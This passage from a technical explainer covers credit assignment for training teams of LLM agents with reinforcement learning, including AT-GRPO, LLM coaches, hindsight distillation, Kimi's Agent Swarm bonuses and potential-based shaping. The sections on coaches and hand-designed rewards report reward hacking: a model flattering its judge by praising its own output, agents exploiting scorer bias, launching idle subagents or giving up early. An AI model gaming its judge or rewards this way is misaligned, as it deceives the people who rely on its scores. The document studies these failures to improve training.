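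Liu and colleagues trained only single agents. For teams, *Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration* (2026) describes a critic that reads every agent's history during training, although each agent acts using only its own history. The paper warns that such critics have difficulty identifying the relevant information in long histories. The critic's estimate also gives the same credit to all agents that act in the same turn. In the pipeline, only one agent acts at a time, so a turn's credit belongs to that agent. In a swarm, the estimate shows when the team's prospects changed but not which agents changed them. Identifying those agents would require a counterfactual comparison between agents.

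### Why GRPO's comparison breaks in a team

GRPO needs no critic because it compares answers to the same prompt. In a team, only the first agent to act has the same prompt in every attempt. If a Coder and a Tester exchange drafts, the Tester's second prompt contains the code and tests from the previous turn, which differ between attempts. Four attempts then give four different prompts, each with only one answer, so GRPO has nothing to compare it with.

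Developers can still compare whole attempts and pass each attempt's advantage to every agent. *Dr. MAS* (2026) describes this approach and notes that some agents act more often than others, so the same attempts can supply many training examples for one agent and few for another. The comparison also mixes easy and hard situations, so a careless Analyst with complete files may look better than a careful one whose files are missing.

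Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stronger-MAS* that mixing situations in this way biases the advantage. Strictly speaking, subtracting the average result of other attempts adds no bias. But that average no longer removes the effect of an agent's situation, so the updates are noisier.

Their alternative, AT-GRPO, which Zhao and colleagues presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, compares answers separately for each agent and turn:

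1. The agent whose turn it is writes four answers to the same prompt.
2. A program scores all four immediately, and the training algorithm compares them with one another.
3. The team continues from the answer with the highest score.
4. The next agent does the same, for up to four turns.

When two agents take four turns each, sampling four answers per turn produces 32 answers. Four complete attempts would produce the same number, but here each answer can be compared with three others to the same prompt.

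The method needs a score for each answer before the attempt is over, so it does not estimate value from final results alone. Zhao and colleagues add a team score and an individual score, weighted equally. In programming, the team score is the share of reference tests that the code passes. The Coder's individual score is mostly that same share, plus small amounts for code that compiles and runs. The Tester's individual score depends mainly on whether a known correct solution passes the Tester's tests.

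Continuing from the highest-scoring answer is safe only if a higher immediate score never means a lower chance of eventual success. Zhao and colleagues assume this, but some of their scores can violate the assumption. In a path-planning task, the agent that writes code can lose 80% of its individual score if a turn ends further from the goal, even when the only route to the goal first leads away from it.

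The results for Qwen3-8B, with a separate copy of the model for each role in the last column, were:

| Task | One agent, GRPO | Untrained team | Team, GRPO | Team, AT-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku (4 × 4) | 54.0% | 72.0% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 14.0% | 16.0% | 30.0% | 98.0% |
| Path planning | 47.0% | 71.0% | 96.0% | 96.0% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 25.7% | 28.0% | 24.2% | 33.1% |
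| CodeContests (programming) | 12.1% | 17.6% | 10.3% | 18.1% |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 18.3% | 36.6% | 33.3% | 57.0% |

The paper's most striking gains are over a single agent, from 14–54% to 96% or more on the three puzzles. Ordinary GRPO achieved the same for the team on two of them, so among the puzzles the new grouping made a clear difference only on Sokoban. The grouping mattered more in programming and mathematics, where ordinary GRPO left the team worse than before training. The Sokoban gain also depended on the model, as AT-GRPO reached only 11.5% with Qwen3-1.7B.

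Zhao and colleagues also replaced the detailed scores with a reward for success and an equal reward for valid formatting. With one shared model, accuracy fell from 96% to 93% on Sokoban and from 93% to 89% on path planning, and stayed at 99.5% on Sudoku. Most of the hand-designed scoring was therefore unnecessary on these puzzles. But in these puzzles an agent can submit a complete Sudoku grid or list of moves in a single turn, and a program can check it immediately. No such check exists for the Data Engineer's table. Its four versions could lead to different final results only if the team finished the pipeline from each of them, which again requires the extra computation of restarts.

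### A score left over from training

Oh and colleagues obtain step scores without restarts or a new critic, by comparing a model that has already had reinforcement learning with the version from before it. Such training usually limits how far the model moves from its earlier version, called the reference. Under that limit, the best possible model $\pi^*$ satisfies

$$A(s,a) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)}$$

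where $A$ is the advantage of action $a$ in situation $s$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference, and $\beta$ is the strength of the limit. If the reference makes a certain tool call 10% of the time and the trained model 40%, the call scores $\beta \log 4 \approx 1.39\beta$. Oh and colleagues call this the progress advantage.

They used it to choose the best of eight attempts by a single agent. Across four benchmarks, the chosen attempts of Qwen3.5-9B succeeded 62.1% of the time, compared with 54.7% for the average attempt and 67.5% for a perfect choice. The formula assumes that training reached the best possible model, which nobody can check for most public models because their developers don't release the full training details.

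Oh and colleagues also tried to find the decisive error in records of failed multi-agent attempts by picking the step with the lowest score. On one of two sets of records, this performed nearly as well as AgenTracer, a method trained specifically for the task. The task was hard for every method.

They did not use the scores to train agents. Doing so would raise another problem, because the scores reflect what the model's developers rewarded earlier, which may not include helping a teammate. If the model never learned in that earlier training to save files for others, the comparison is unlikely to show that forgetting to save one was a mistake.

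### Rewarding points on the way to a solution

When no attempt ever succeeds, estimates based only on final results are zero at every turn, so every turn's credit is zero too. Fu and colleagues' progressive point matching gets the missing information from a reference solution. It counts how many of the solution's intermediate results an attempt has reached and rewards each segment for the increase in that count.

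In the pipeline, agents could earn one point for each of the three data files, the trained model and `submission.csv`. In the failed attempt, the Data Engineer earns two points for two files, the Modeler earns one for the model, and the Analyst earns none. The Data Engineer therefore gets a negative advantage compared with attempts in which it saved all three files, even if every attempt eventually failed.

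An attempt that reaches the goal gets all the points, including any it skipped. Without this rule, a team that found a shorter route could earn less than one that followed the reference closely and failed at the end. Fu and colleagues prove that with it, the best policy is the same as under a reward for the final result only, provided that some policy practically always succeeds.

Without that condition, training can favour a method that never reaches the goal. Suppose a task has ten points and no available method always succeeds. One method always earns nine points but never reaches the goal. Another reaches the goal 80% of the time, earning all ten points, and otherwise earns nothing. The first averages nine points and the second eight.

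Fu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics problems that it had failed to solve in 16 attempts of up to 8,000 tokens each. Their method did best on these problems, ahead of one that starts the model partway through a reference solution. When they later allowed the model 16,000 tokens, it did better after training with a 4,000-token limit than with an 8,000-token limit. The model had learned to guess early under the longer limit, but under the shorter one it could not finish at all, so it learned only from its progress.

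On less extreme problems, the advantage was small or absent. Accuracy on new problems from the same collection was 45.9%, compared with 44.1% for GRPO, but on the AIME 2025 competition it was 53.5%, compared with 56.0% for GRPO.

A program can check whether a file exists, but in open-ended reasoning another language model has to judge whether an attempt has reached a given point. This judgment is narrower than deciding whether a step was good, but it can still be wrong. The method also needs a reference solution for every training task.

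### From one agent to a team

Most of these methods come from work on single agents. Of the 56 main methods in Zhang's survey, which covers work up to July 2026, only four were designed for teams. Feng et al. and Fu et al. trained only single models. *AgentOPSD* (2026) updates a running estimate of how likely success is after each turn, without a critic or extra attempts, and reports its gains on ALFWorld's household tasks.

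The same definition of value works for a team, because the history can include every agent's turns, but value is harder to estimate. A restart has to restore each agent's context, unread messages and shared files, and a same-state comparison has to match all of these too. A critic also has to keep up with several agents that change at once, because the harm from a problem such as a missing test file can be minor or severe, depending on the Analyst.

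Training each agent well on its own does not remove the need to solve these problems. When Zhao and colleagues trained two Qwen3-1.7B agents separately on path planning and then combined them, the pair succeeded 16% of the time. Two agents trained together succeeded 96% of the time, but swapping their roles reduced this to 6%.

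## Using a language model to score each action

Anyone can see that the Data Engineer left out `X_test.pkl` by reading the failed pipeline's log, without restarting the attempt hundreds of times. A language model can also read the log and score each action, but the quality of the scores depends on the model's judgement.

### From human labels to model scores

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) asked people to label each step of a mathematical solution as positive, neutral or negative. They released about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions written by a version of GPT-4, and trained a process reward model to predict the labels. They scored each solution by multiplying the probabilities that its steps were correct, so a solution with three steps rated 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5 would score about 0.41.

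On 234 questions from recent exams, the reward model trained on step labels picked a right answer from 100 candidates 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a model trained only on final answers and 61.3% for a majority vote. The two reward models learned from different solutions, but step labels also gave better results in a smaller comparison that trained both models on the same solutions. Uesato and colleagues found in 2022 that both kinds of feedback led to similar accuracy on primary-school problems. Lightman and colleagues think the earlier experiment used too little step feedback to show a difference.

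These reward models were used only to choose between finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them. Training is a harder test of a reward model, because the model being trained keeps changing in whatever way raises its score. The DeepSeek-R1 paper gives this as one of the reasons for abandoning step scores.

Human labels are also expensive, so Lightman and colleagues used their largest reward model instead of people to label solutions for training smaller reward models. A general-purpose language model can even score actions from written instructions alone.

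### A coach in the pipeline

Li and colleagues call their coaching method MAPPA. The coach is a version of Gemini, which scores one action at a time. It sees:

- the agent's role;
- everything the agent received as input;
- what the agent wrote;
- the output of any tool the agent called, including error messages.

The coach scores each action from 0 to 10, and the training program rescales the score to between 0 and 1. Li and colleagues found that a ten-point scale worked better than asking for decimals, probably because language models' training data contains many ratings out of ten. The coach receives the correct answer, or the measured accuracy of the predictions, only when it scores the last agent's final action.

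For the data-science pipeline, the coach's instructions specify which agent is at fault for a missing file. If the Analyst's code stops because `X_test.pkl` does not exist, the Data Engineer is at fault, and if `model.pkl` is missing, the Modeler is. A person has already written down how the agents depend on one another, so the coach does not have to work it out.

The scoring scale in the same instructions partly conflicts with this rule. It suggests 6–7 for an agent that saved most of its files and 2–3 for one whose code crashed because of an earlier agent's failure. Taken literally, a Data Engineer who saved two of three files would score higher than the Analyst whose code crashed because the third was missing. The coach may give more weight to the rule about blame, but none of the four evaluations that Li and colleagues publish involves a missing file, so they don't show whether it does.

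Each action is then credited with its own score plus the scores of later actions:

$$A_t = \sum_{\tau \ge t} r_\tau$$

Here $r_\tau$ is the score of action $\tau$, minus a small penalty for moving away from the original model. If the Data Engineer's three turns score 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, they receive 1.8, 1.4 and 0.8, so early work gets credit for the later work it made possible. According to the paper's appendix, the sum covers only one agent's own actions. A low score for the Analyst therefore doesn't reduce what the Data Engineer receives, and one agent is blamed for another's failure only if the coach assigns that blame.

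Summing the scores also rewards taking more turns. Three turns that score 0.6 each add up to 1.8, twice the total for a single turn that scores 0.9. In the mathematics pipeline, the Code Executor can take up to five turns, and the larger of the two models that Li and colleagues trained made many more successful tool calls as training went on. They interpret this as better use of tools, but the reward for extra turns may also have contributed.

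Li and colleagues chose the algorithm REINFORCE++ over GRPO because the inputs of later agents differ between attempts. REINFORCE++ subtracts the average over all agents and tasks in the batch, then divides by the batch's standard deviation. Because that average does not reflect how hard each task is, mediocre work on an easy task can get a positive advantage, and good work on a hard task can get a negative one.

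### What the coached teams achieved

Li and colleagues trained the mathematics pipeline on 512 older problems from the AIME competition. They tested it on the 30 AIME problems from 2025 and on 32 problems from the easier AMC, with four attempts at each.

| Test | Model | Untrained team | Best checkpoint | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 24.2% | 29.2% | 5.0 |
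| AIME | Qwen3-4B | 49.2% | 66.7% | 17.5 |
| AMC | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 60.9% | 78.1% | 17.2 |
| AMC | Qwen3-4B | 78.1% | 85.9% | 7.8 |

The data-science pipeline was trained on 64 tasks and tested on six others. Valid submissions rose from 12 of 24 attempts (50.0%) to 16 (66.7%).

Each figure comes from a single training run and from the checkpoint (saved version of the model) that scored highest on the test. Choosing the checkpoint this way inflates the results. The data-science team took the test 42 times, once after every second update. If every attempt had been a coin flip throughout training, the best of the 42 results would still have been about 72%. Results on the same six tasks would vary less than coin flips, but selection could still explain much of the 16.7-point gain. It could also explain the two smaller gains in mathematics, but is unlikely to explain the two larger ones.

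A more basic problem is that the paper compares the coached teams only with untrained ones. Neither the main experiments nor the appendices include a team trained on the final result alone, although for mathematics problems a program could easily provide that reward by checking the answer. The results therefore show that training with a coach can work, but not that the coach was necessary.

Another experiment suggests how much a reward for the final result alone could have achieved. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Multi-Agent Communication into Token-Level Credit with On Policy Self Distillation*, trained a Solver and a Verifier from the same Qwen3-4B model. With GRPO and a reward for the final answer only, accuracy on AIME 2025 rose from 16.7% to 32.5%. The 15.8-point gain is close to the coached team's 17.5, although the experiments used different prompts and training problems,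 and Wang and colleagues turned off the model's extended reasoning.

Li and colleagues estimate that each training run makes 3,000 to 10,000 calls to the coach, which cost $50 to $150 in total. Waiting for its replies was the main bottleneck in mathematics runs that lasted 8 to 12 hours.

### Higher scores for one kind of task

The data-science tasks are either classification tasks, which ask for a category, such as whether a patient will have a stroke, or regression tasks, which ask for a number. After 11 passes through the training tasks, the success rate had risen on both. After 21 passes, it was still 87.5% on regression, but on classification it had fallen from 56.2% back to its starting level of 43.8%.

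Li and colleagues found that the coach gave higher scores on regression tasks throughout. The gap grew from 1.15 to 1.67 points for the Data Engineer but shrank from 1.80 to 0.77 for the Analyst. The researchers suspect the agents learned to exploit this preference.

The explanation is incomplete, because the agents could not choose their tasks. If the coach adds one point to every action on regression tasks, good or bad, an agent cannot earn that point by changing its behaviour. The bonus leaves the average update unchanged, just as subtracting a baseline does, but it makes individual updates noisier. In a small batch, training would reinforce almost any action on regression and discourage almost any action on classification, which could damage classification over a few dozen updates. GRPO would cancel a uniform bonus of this kind, because it compares scores only between attempts at the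 same task.

The agents may also have earned some of the higher scores. Regression attempts succeeded more often even before training. The instructions also cap the Analyst's score according to measured accuracy. An error below 10% of the data's range allows a 9, and successful regression attempts already averaged 9.8% before training. Demonstrating bias would require comparing the scores for equally good work on both kinds of task.

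Classification success rose from 7 of 16 attempts to 9, then fell back to 7. With so few attempts, both the rise and the decline could easily be chance. The gap in scores is better established than the harm Li and colleagues attribute to it.

### Text written to please the judge

A model can also raise its scores by changing what the judge reads. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a clear case from training a single model to imitate computer environments, for instance by predicting what a terminal will print after a command. A language model judged each prediction on five qualities. The trained model began to praise itself in the predicted output, for example by stating that an operation had succeeded "with all fields correctly populated". It also repeated key terms from the judge's instructions.

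The Qwen team responded with three changes at once. First, for some tasks, a program checked the prediction and gave it either 0 or 25 points, and the team combined this score with the judge's score of 5 to 25 points in a ratio of one to nine. Second, the judge had to require an exact match wherever only one output could be right. Third, the team showed the judge the model's predicted output but not its reasoning.

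Praise cannot change the result of the program's check, so the check helps tie the score to correctness. How much it helps depends on its weight. If the ratio applies directly to the two scores, failing the check lowers the combined score by 2.5 points, but praise that raises the judge's total by 3 points adds back 2.7. The check also does nothing about praise that leaves the checked part correct. The other two changes may therefore have mattered as much as the check.

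An agent in the pipeline could do something similar. The coach reads tool output, and an Analyst can write code that prints "all checks passed". The score for the Analyst's last action is tied to measured accuracy, but the Data Engineer's and Modeler's scores are not. Li and colleagues warn that coach scores may rise while the team stops improving. Between the 11th and 21st passes, the Data Engineer's average score rose from 5.09 to 5.60 while the team's successes fell from 16 to 14. These changes are too small to show that the Data Engineer was misleading the coach.

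### Scoring words with hindsight

Developers can score an action using what the agents found out later, instead of asking a judge for a number. Wang and colleagues propose OPSD4MAS, in which an agent's own model reassesses the words it wrote earlier.

1. The Solver and the Verifier make several attempts at a problem, and a program checks the final answers.
2. For each response, an outside language model reads up to four later responses and extracts short facts from them, such as a correction.
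3. Two filters discard facts that seem unhelpful.
4. The agent's model calculates how likely it was to write each token of its original response, first without the remaining facts and then with them in view.
5. Tokens that become more likely with the facts receive positive credit, and tokens that become less likely receive negative credit.

The credit for token $y_t$ is

$$\delta_t = \log \pi(y_t \mid \text{context, facts}) - \log \pi(y_t \mid \text{context})$$

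where $\pi$ is the probability the model assigns. In one problem, the agents had to factor 2123. A later response pointed out that 13 × 163 is 2119 and gave the right factors, 11 and 193. Suppose an earlier response had proposed 163, with a probability of 0.4 at the time. If the correction lowers this to 0.1, the token's credit is log(0.1/0.4) ≈ −1.39, while neighbouring words that were fine receive almost none. Training adds this credit to GRPO's usual update and gives it less weight as training goes on. The finished agents need neither the facts nor the outside model. *MAS-OPD* (2026) describes a related method, in which a separate, frozen model acts as the teacher.

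| Test | Untrained team | GRPO | OPSD4MAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMC23 | 56.6% | 68.1% | 82.2% |
| AIME 2024 | 22.5% | 48.3% | 62.5% |
| AIME 2025 | 16.7% | 32.5% | 50.0% |
| MATH-500 | 83.5% | 91.0% | 91.5% |
| OlympiadBench | 46.8% | 56.1% | 60.3% |
| Minerva | 33.3% | 36.8% | 39.4% |

OPSD4MAS beat GRPO by 8.9 points on average and beat DAPO, a refinement of GRPO, by 6.1. These results provide the comparison with outcome-only training that MAPPA lacks. Wang and colleagues chose their checkpoints on separate validation problems, but they tested only mathematics and one small model.

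Most of the benefit depended on the second filter. It removes one fact at a time and checks how the probabilities of the original tokens change. A fact passes only if it mostly makes a response from a more successful attempt more likely, or one from a less successful attempt less likely. This filter rejected a formula that contradicted the problem's starting values, although the first filter had given it the highest possible rating.

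Without the second filter, which uses the final result to decide which of the teammates' comments to trust, training with hindsight scored lower than GRPO alone. Across the three competition tests, GRPO alone averaged 49.6% and the full method 64.9%. Showing the model the later messages unedited gave 33.2%, only slightly above the untrained team's 31.9%. Showing it extracted facts instead gave 42.6%, and adding only the first filter gave 43.0%.

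If every attempt at a problem fails, all advantages are zero, no fact can pass the second filter, and the agents learn nothing from that problem. MAPPA's coach can still score such attempts.

It is also unclear how much the agents learn from one another. The outside model has instructions to check each response against the problem, even when the later message points out no error, so some of the "facts" may be its own corrections. A fair test would either give GRPO the same outside help in another form or let the agents' own model extract the facts.

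### Is judging easier than doing?

Both methods assume that a model can recognise a good step more easily than it can produce one. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) makes the usual argument that a model solving a problem must find a whole chain of valid deductions among many possible ones, while a checker only has to test each link. Li and colleagues add that their coach sees the results of running the code, which the agent did not have when writing it.

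*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models judge steps more reliably than they write them, using 200 solutions to olympiad-level problems, most of them proofs. Mathematicians labelled all 1,860 steps as correct or incorrect. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 then judged the steps of their own solutions. On nearly every problem, each model judged a larger share of steps correctly than it had written correctly.

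This is weaker support than it seems, because if 60% of a solution's steps are right, a judge that approves every step is also right 60% of the time. To be right more often than the writer, the judge only has to reject more wrong steps than correct ones.

Many judges came close to approving everything. The published scores imply that GPT-4.1 accepted about 98% of correct steps but caught only about 14% of faulty ones, so it was only 12 percentage points more likely to approve a correct step than a faulty one. For GPT-5 the difference was 73 points. The best judges were roughly the models that were best at solving problems. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones should do better. But a coach must be called thousands of times per run, so developers have a reason to choose a cheap model.

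A judge does not have to be right every time. Random mistakes weaken the training signal but leave its direction correct, and more attempts can compensate. Consistent mistakes are worse, because training favours whatever the judge wrongly approves. Pandit and colleagues found that one fairly strong judge tended to accept claims that a solution had only partly justified. A judge that gives almost everything the same score is useless too. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) shows that a constant score adds nothing to GRPO's ranking of attempts by their results.

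Tool use also makes agents harder to judge, because exploration can look like error. In *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), people labelled 8,509 actions by single agents as helpful, neutral or harmful. Two people agreed on 89.1% of the actions, while three leading models matched the final labels on 67% to 72%. Models leaned towards positive labels and had trouble telling neutral actions from harmful ones.

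Identifying the cause of a failed attempt is even harder. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) gave three models 311 records of a household agent's failures, each with 30 steps and one deliberately inserted error. The models identified the step with the error 56% to 59% of the time, far above chance. In failed conversations between several agents, GPT-4.1 identified the exact set of faulty agents in 20.7% of cases. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) notes that human annotators often disagree on such questions too.

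Training a judge on labelled failures can make it look better than it is. Xu and Gao trained judges on the household records, and these judges found nearly every error, but mostly by detecting where the agent's written reasoning stopped. The procedure for inserting errors had left no reasoning after the faulty step. When Xu and Gao added reasoning to the later steps, the trained judges lost 31 to 99 points of accuracy, while untrained judges lost at most nine.

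The assumption therefore holds best when the judge has something definite to check. For example, a judge with a list of saved files can easily spot a missing file. *ExpRL* (2026) gives its judge a reference solution and tells it to compare answers with that solution rather than solve the problem itself. The assumption is weaker for factual claims, because checking a claim can take the same knowledge as making it. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites cases where models were better at producing answers than at verifying them.

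### Sensible steps that don't help

Even a model that judged the quality of actions perfectly could train the wrong behaviour, because a reasonable action doesn't necessarily bring the team closer to success. In the records that Fan and colleagues collected, the quality of an action was only loosely connected to the team's progress.

| Type of task | Helpful actions in failed attempts | Harmful actions in successful attempts |
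|---|---|---|
| Questions that need several facts (HotpotQA) | 25.5% | 14.0% |
| Web research (GAIA) | 27.1% | 12.4% |
| Calls to software tools (BFCL) | 64.3% | 3.8% |
| Customer service (τ²-Bench) | 47.3% | 8.0% |

The weakest of the five models studied had the lowest success rate but a relatively high share of helpful actions, because it often gave up early on difficult tasks, which left it less time to make mistakes. Training on the average score per action would encourage giving up early. Training on the sum, as MAPPA does, has the opposite flaw of encouraging agents to continue.

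Human labellers ran into the same problem in mathematics. Lightman and colleagues told them to label a correct and reasonable step positive only if it also made progress, and neutral otherwise. In the first phase, each solution continued from a randomly selected positive step, or from a neutral one if no step was positive. Some solutions got stuck in long runs of neutral steps that made very slow progress. Experiments by Fu and colleagues, in which rewards for logical consistency did badly on long problems, suggest the same problem.

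Li and colleagues' examples do not settle the question. The coach gave 8 out of 10 to a Problem Solver that tested and corrected one of its assumptions but then abandoned the right approach and never reached an answer. It gave 6 to a Data Engineer whose code silently discarded the new features it had created. Self-correction may well be worth teaching, but the coach cannot determine from one attempt whether it makes later success more likely.

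Li and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. A coach that doesn't know the outcome has to criticise everything an agent could improve, without knowing which improvements matter. They propose a second pass that starts from the final result and works backwards. At each step, the coach decides how much of the result that step explains and passes the rest to the step before. The reward would then be

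$$f_t = \alpha\,p_t + \beta\,\Delta_t$$

where $p_t$ is the original quality score, $\Delta_t$ is the share of the result that the coach attributes to the step, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set their weights. In the pipeline, most of the failure should pass through the Analyst and the Modeler to the Data Engineer. Li and colleagues have not tested this, and it would require the coach to find the cause of a failure, which current judges often get wrong.

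A developer may sometimes want the score not to match the result, for instance to reward an Analyst for honestly reporting a missing file.

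## Hand-designed reward components

A coach needs a model call for every action, but a simple program can recognise some behaviour, such as saving a file, calling a tool or launching a subagent. A designer can attach a fixed bonus to any of these with almost no extra compute. But the designer has to guess which behaviour helps, and training will favour any easier way to collect the bonus.

Zhang's survey of team training sorts rewards into eight families. Seven are basic: the team's result, an agent's own result, performance in a role, the quality of a step, tool use, debate or verification, and how an orchestrator divides and assigns the work. The eighth combines several of the others, and most of the larger systems use it. People had set the weights by hand in every combination Zhang reviewed. The individual rewards also lead to typical failures.

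| The designer pays for | Agents can collect it by | A countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Launching subagents | launching many that do nothing useful | also reward finished subtasks, then fade out both bonuses |
| Successful tool calls | making redundant calls | pay only if the final result is good |
| Messages that a judge rates highly | writing longer messages | reward settling the question |
| Using a teammate's code | wrapping it in a function that adds nothing | train on problems that divide naturally |
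| Using few tokens | giving up early | charge only successful attempts, as *s3* does |

### An orchestrator that stops delegating

The best-documented example is Agent Swarm, a mode of a model with about a trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026) describes an orchestrator that decides whether to split a task, creates up to 100 subagents and chooses their specialities.

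Reinforcement learning changes only the orchestrator. The subagents are frozen earlier versions of the model, and the training program treats their answers like other tool output, such as search results. The Kimi Team chose this arrangement because a right or wrong final answer doesn't show which subagents worked well. Freezing the subagents avoids having to divide the credit among them. It also keeps their behaviour the same during training, apart from one planned switch from small subagents to larger ones.

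Freezing the subagents has drawbacks too. The orchestrator's reward still depends partly on chance, because a sensible division of the task can fail when one subagent misreads a page. The subagents also never learn to write reports that suit the orchestrator.

According to Kimi's announcement of the model, a common failure in such training is "serial collapse", in which the orchestrator does everything itself. Suppose it succeeds 60% of the time alone and 40% of the time when it first tries delegating, although practice would raise its success rate with delegation to 80%. Training on the result makes working alone more likely, so the orchestrator delegates less and less and never gets the practice.

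The Kimi Team therefore added two terms to the reward for the task:

$$r = \lambda_1\, r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2\, r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}$$

- $r_{\text{perf}}$ scores the final result.
- $r_{\text{parallel}}$ pays for creating subagents, to prevent serial collapse.
- $r_{\text{finish}}$ pays for the share of subtasks that subagents complete. It is there to prevent "spurious parallelism", in which the orchestrator collects the first bonus by launching many subagents without dividing the task sensibly.

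Zhang describes $r_{\text{parallel}}$ as a reward for speedup, but the Kimi Team calls it an "instantiation reward". Idle subagents can earn a reward for being created, but not one for speedup.

In the example, a bonus worth 0.3 would raise the average reward for delegating to 0.7, compared with 0.6 for working alone. The orchestrator would keep delegating, and once it succeeded at this 80% of the time, delegating would earn more than working alone even without the bonus. The completion term can also be exploited, because an orchestrator can assign trivial subtasks that are sure to be finished. The Kimi Team reduced both bonus weights, $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, to zero over the course of training.

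### Critical steps

The Kimi Team also limited how long an attempt could take, using a measure that favours working in parallel. It divides an attempt into stages. In each stage $t$, the orchestrator either calls a tool itself or launches a group of subagents, and the measure counts the orchestrator's own steps plus those of the slowest subagent:

$$\text{CriticalSteps} = \sum_{t}\left(S^{(t)}_{\text{main}} + \max_i S^{(t)}_{\text{sub},i}\right)$$

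If three parallel subagents take 10, 4 and 6 steps, only the longest run counts, so they add 10 steps. The orchestrator's step brings the stage to 11, although the agents took 21 steps in total. Dividing the same work more evenly, into 7, 7 and 6 steps, reduces the count to 8. Launching the original three subagents one after another would instead give 11 + 5 + 7 = 23.

Under this limit, an orchestrator that works alone runs out of steps on a large task. The Kimi Team chose training tasks that would cause this, such as searching many independent sources or reading very long documents. The prompts contained no instructions to delegate.

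Critical steps measure time and are a poor guide to cost. A fourth subagent that takes three steps and does nothing useful leaves the count in the example at 11, even though those steps cost money. The measure also treats every step as equally long.

Unlike the two bonuses, the time limit applied in evaluation as well as in training. The orchestrator therefore never learned from task success alone. By the end of training, its objective was to succeed within this designed limit on tasks chosen because they suit delegation.

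### What Agent Swarm achieved

| Test | Kimi K2.5 alone | Agent Swarm |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (facts that are hard to find online) | 60.6% | 78.4% |
| WideSearch (collecting many items) | 72.7% | 79.0% |
| Moonshot's own swarm test | 41.6% | 58.3% |

The company designed the third test to favor dividing the work. On BrowseComp, letting the single agent discard its accumulated history when its context fills up raises its score to 74.9%, which removes most of the swarm's 17.8-point lead. Much of the swarm's advantage there seems to come from keeping each agent's context short. The Kimi Team similarly describes the swarm as a way of managing context.

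The swarm can also use far more computation than a single agent. On BrowseComp, the orchestrator could take 15 steps and each subagent up to 100. These comparisons don't show how well a single agent would do with as much computation.

Agent Swarm's more distinctive gain was in speed. On WideSearch, it reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times faster than the single agent, and its speed advantage grew as the target score rose from 30% to 70%. In its announcement, Kimi gives the same range for the reduction in critical steps and also reports an 80% cut in running time in internal tests.

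These figures don't isolate the effect of the two bonuses, because they compare the swarm with a single agent, not with a swarm trained without the bonuses. Accuracy and the number of parallel subagents both rose during training. That fits the Kimi Team's account, but the limit on critical steps alone could have produced the same pattern.

### Bonuses that leave the goal unchanged

Some bonuses can speed up learning without changing which behaviour is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, identified them for a single learner. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, which might measure how close the state is to the goal. For a step from $s$ to $s'$, the learner receives the extra reward

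$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, by which the learner multiplies a reward for each step of delay. The theorem states that adding $F$ leaves the best policies unchanged, whatever potentials the designer chooses. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that a designer who uses any other form of bonus risks making an inferior policy look best, unless they know more about the task.

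The reason is that the bonuses cancel when one adds them up over an attempt that visits states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The potentials of the intermediate states cancel, since each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the final state has potential zero, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. This term is the same for every attempt from the same starting point, so it cannot change which attempt scores best.

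In the data-science pipeline, the potential could be 0.1 for each data file that currently exists, with $\gamma = 1$. Saving a file then adds 0.1 to the reward, and deleting one subtracts 0.1. When the attempt ends, the potential drops to zero, so a team with three files loses 0.3. These changes sum to zero over the attempt, but the Data Engineer still gets feedback as soon as it saves a file.

A simpler rule would give 0.1 for every save and subtract nothing for deletions. An agent could then save and delete the same file twenty times and earn 2, twice the reward for a perfect submission. In a lecture on the theorem, Klassen (2016) describes a real case in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent learning to ride a bicycle for moving towards a goal but did not penalize it for moving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

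Ng, Harada and Russell found that potentials based on distance or completed subgoals could shorten learning substantially. Klassen notes that the ideal potential is the value of the state under the best policy, because the learner can then tell immediately whether a step helped. Critics make it possible to credit each turn with the change in a value estimate, which uses the same formula with a learned potential.

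However, a bonus of this kind has no effect on GRPO in its usual form, which adds up all the rewards of an attempt before comparing it with other attempts at the same prompt. With $\gamma = 1$, the bonus changes every total by the same $-\Phi(s_0)$, which cancels when the algorithm subtracts the average. The bonus can only help an algorithm that assigns credit to individual steps.

### Several learners

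*Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2011) extended the theorem to agents that learn together. With several agents, there may be no single best policy for each, so the paper considered Nash equilibria, which are combinations of behaviour in which no agent can gain by changing alone. A potential-based bonus changes an agent's total reward by a constant, whatever the agents do. An agent that could not gain by changing its behaviour before the bonus still cannot gain after it, so the equilibria stay the same.

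The agents may still reach a different equilibrium, because the bonus affects what they try early on. Devlin and Kudenko demonstrated this in a small game. The first agent chooses between a safe route, which pays 9, and a risky one. On the risky route, each agent picks one of two actions, and they earn 10 if they match and lose 10 if they don't. The researchers trained pairs of agents 100 times under each of these conditions:

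| Bonus | What the agents learned |
|---|---|
| None | to match, 72% of the time |
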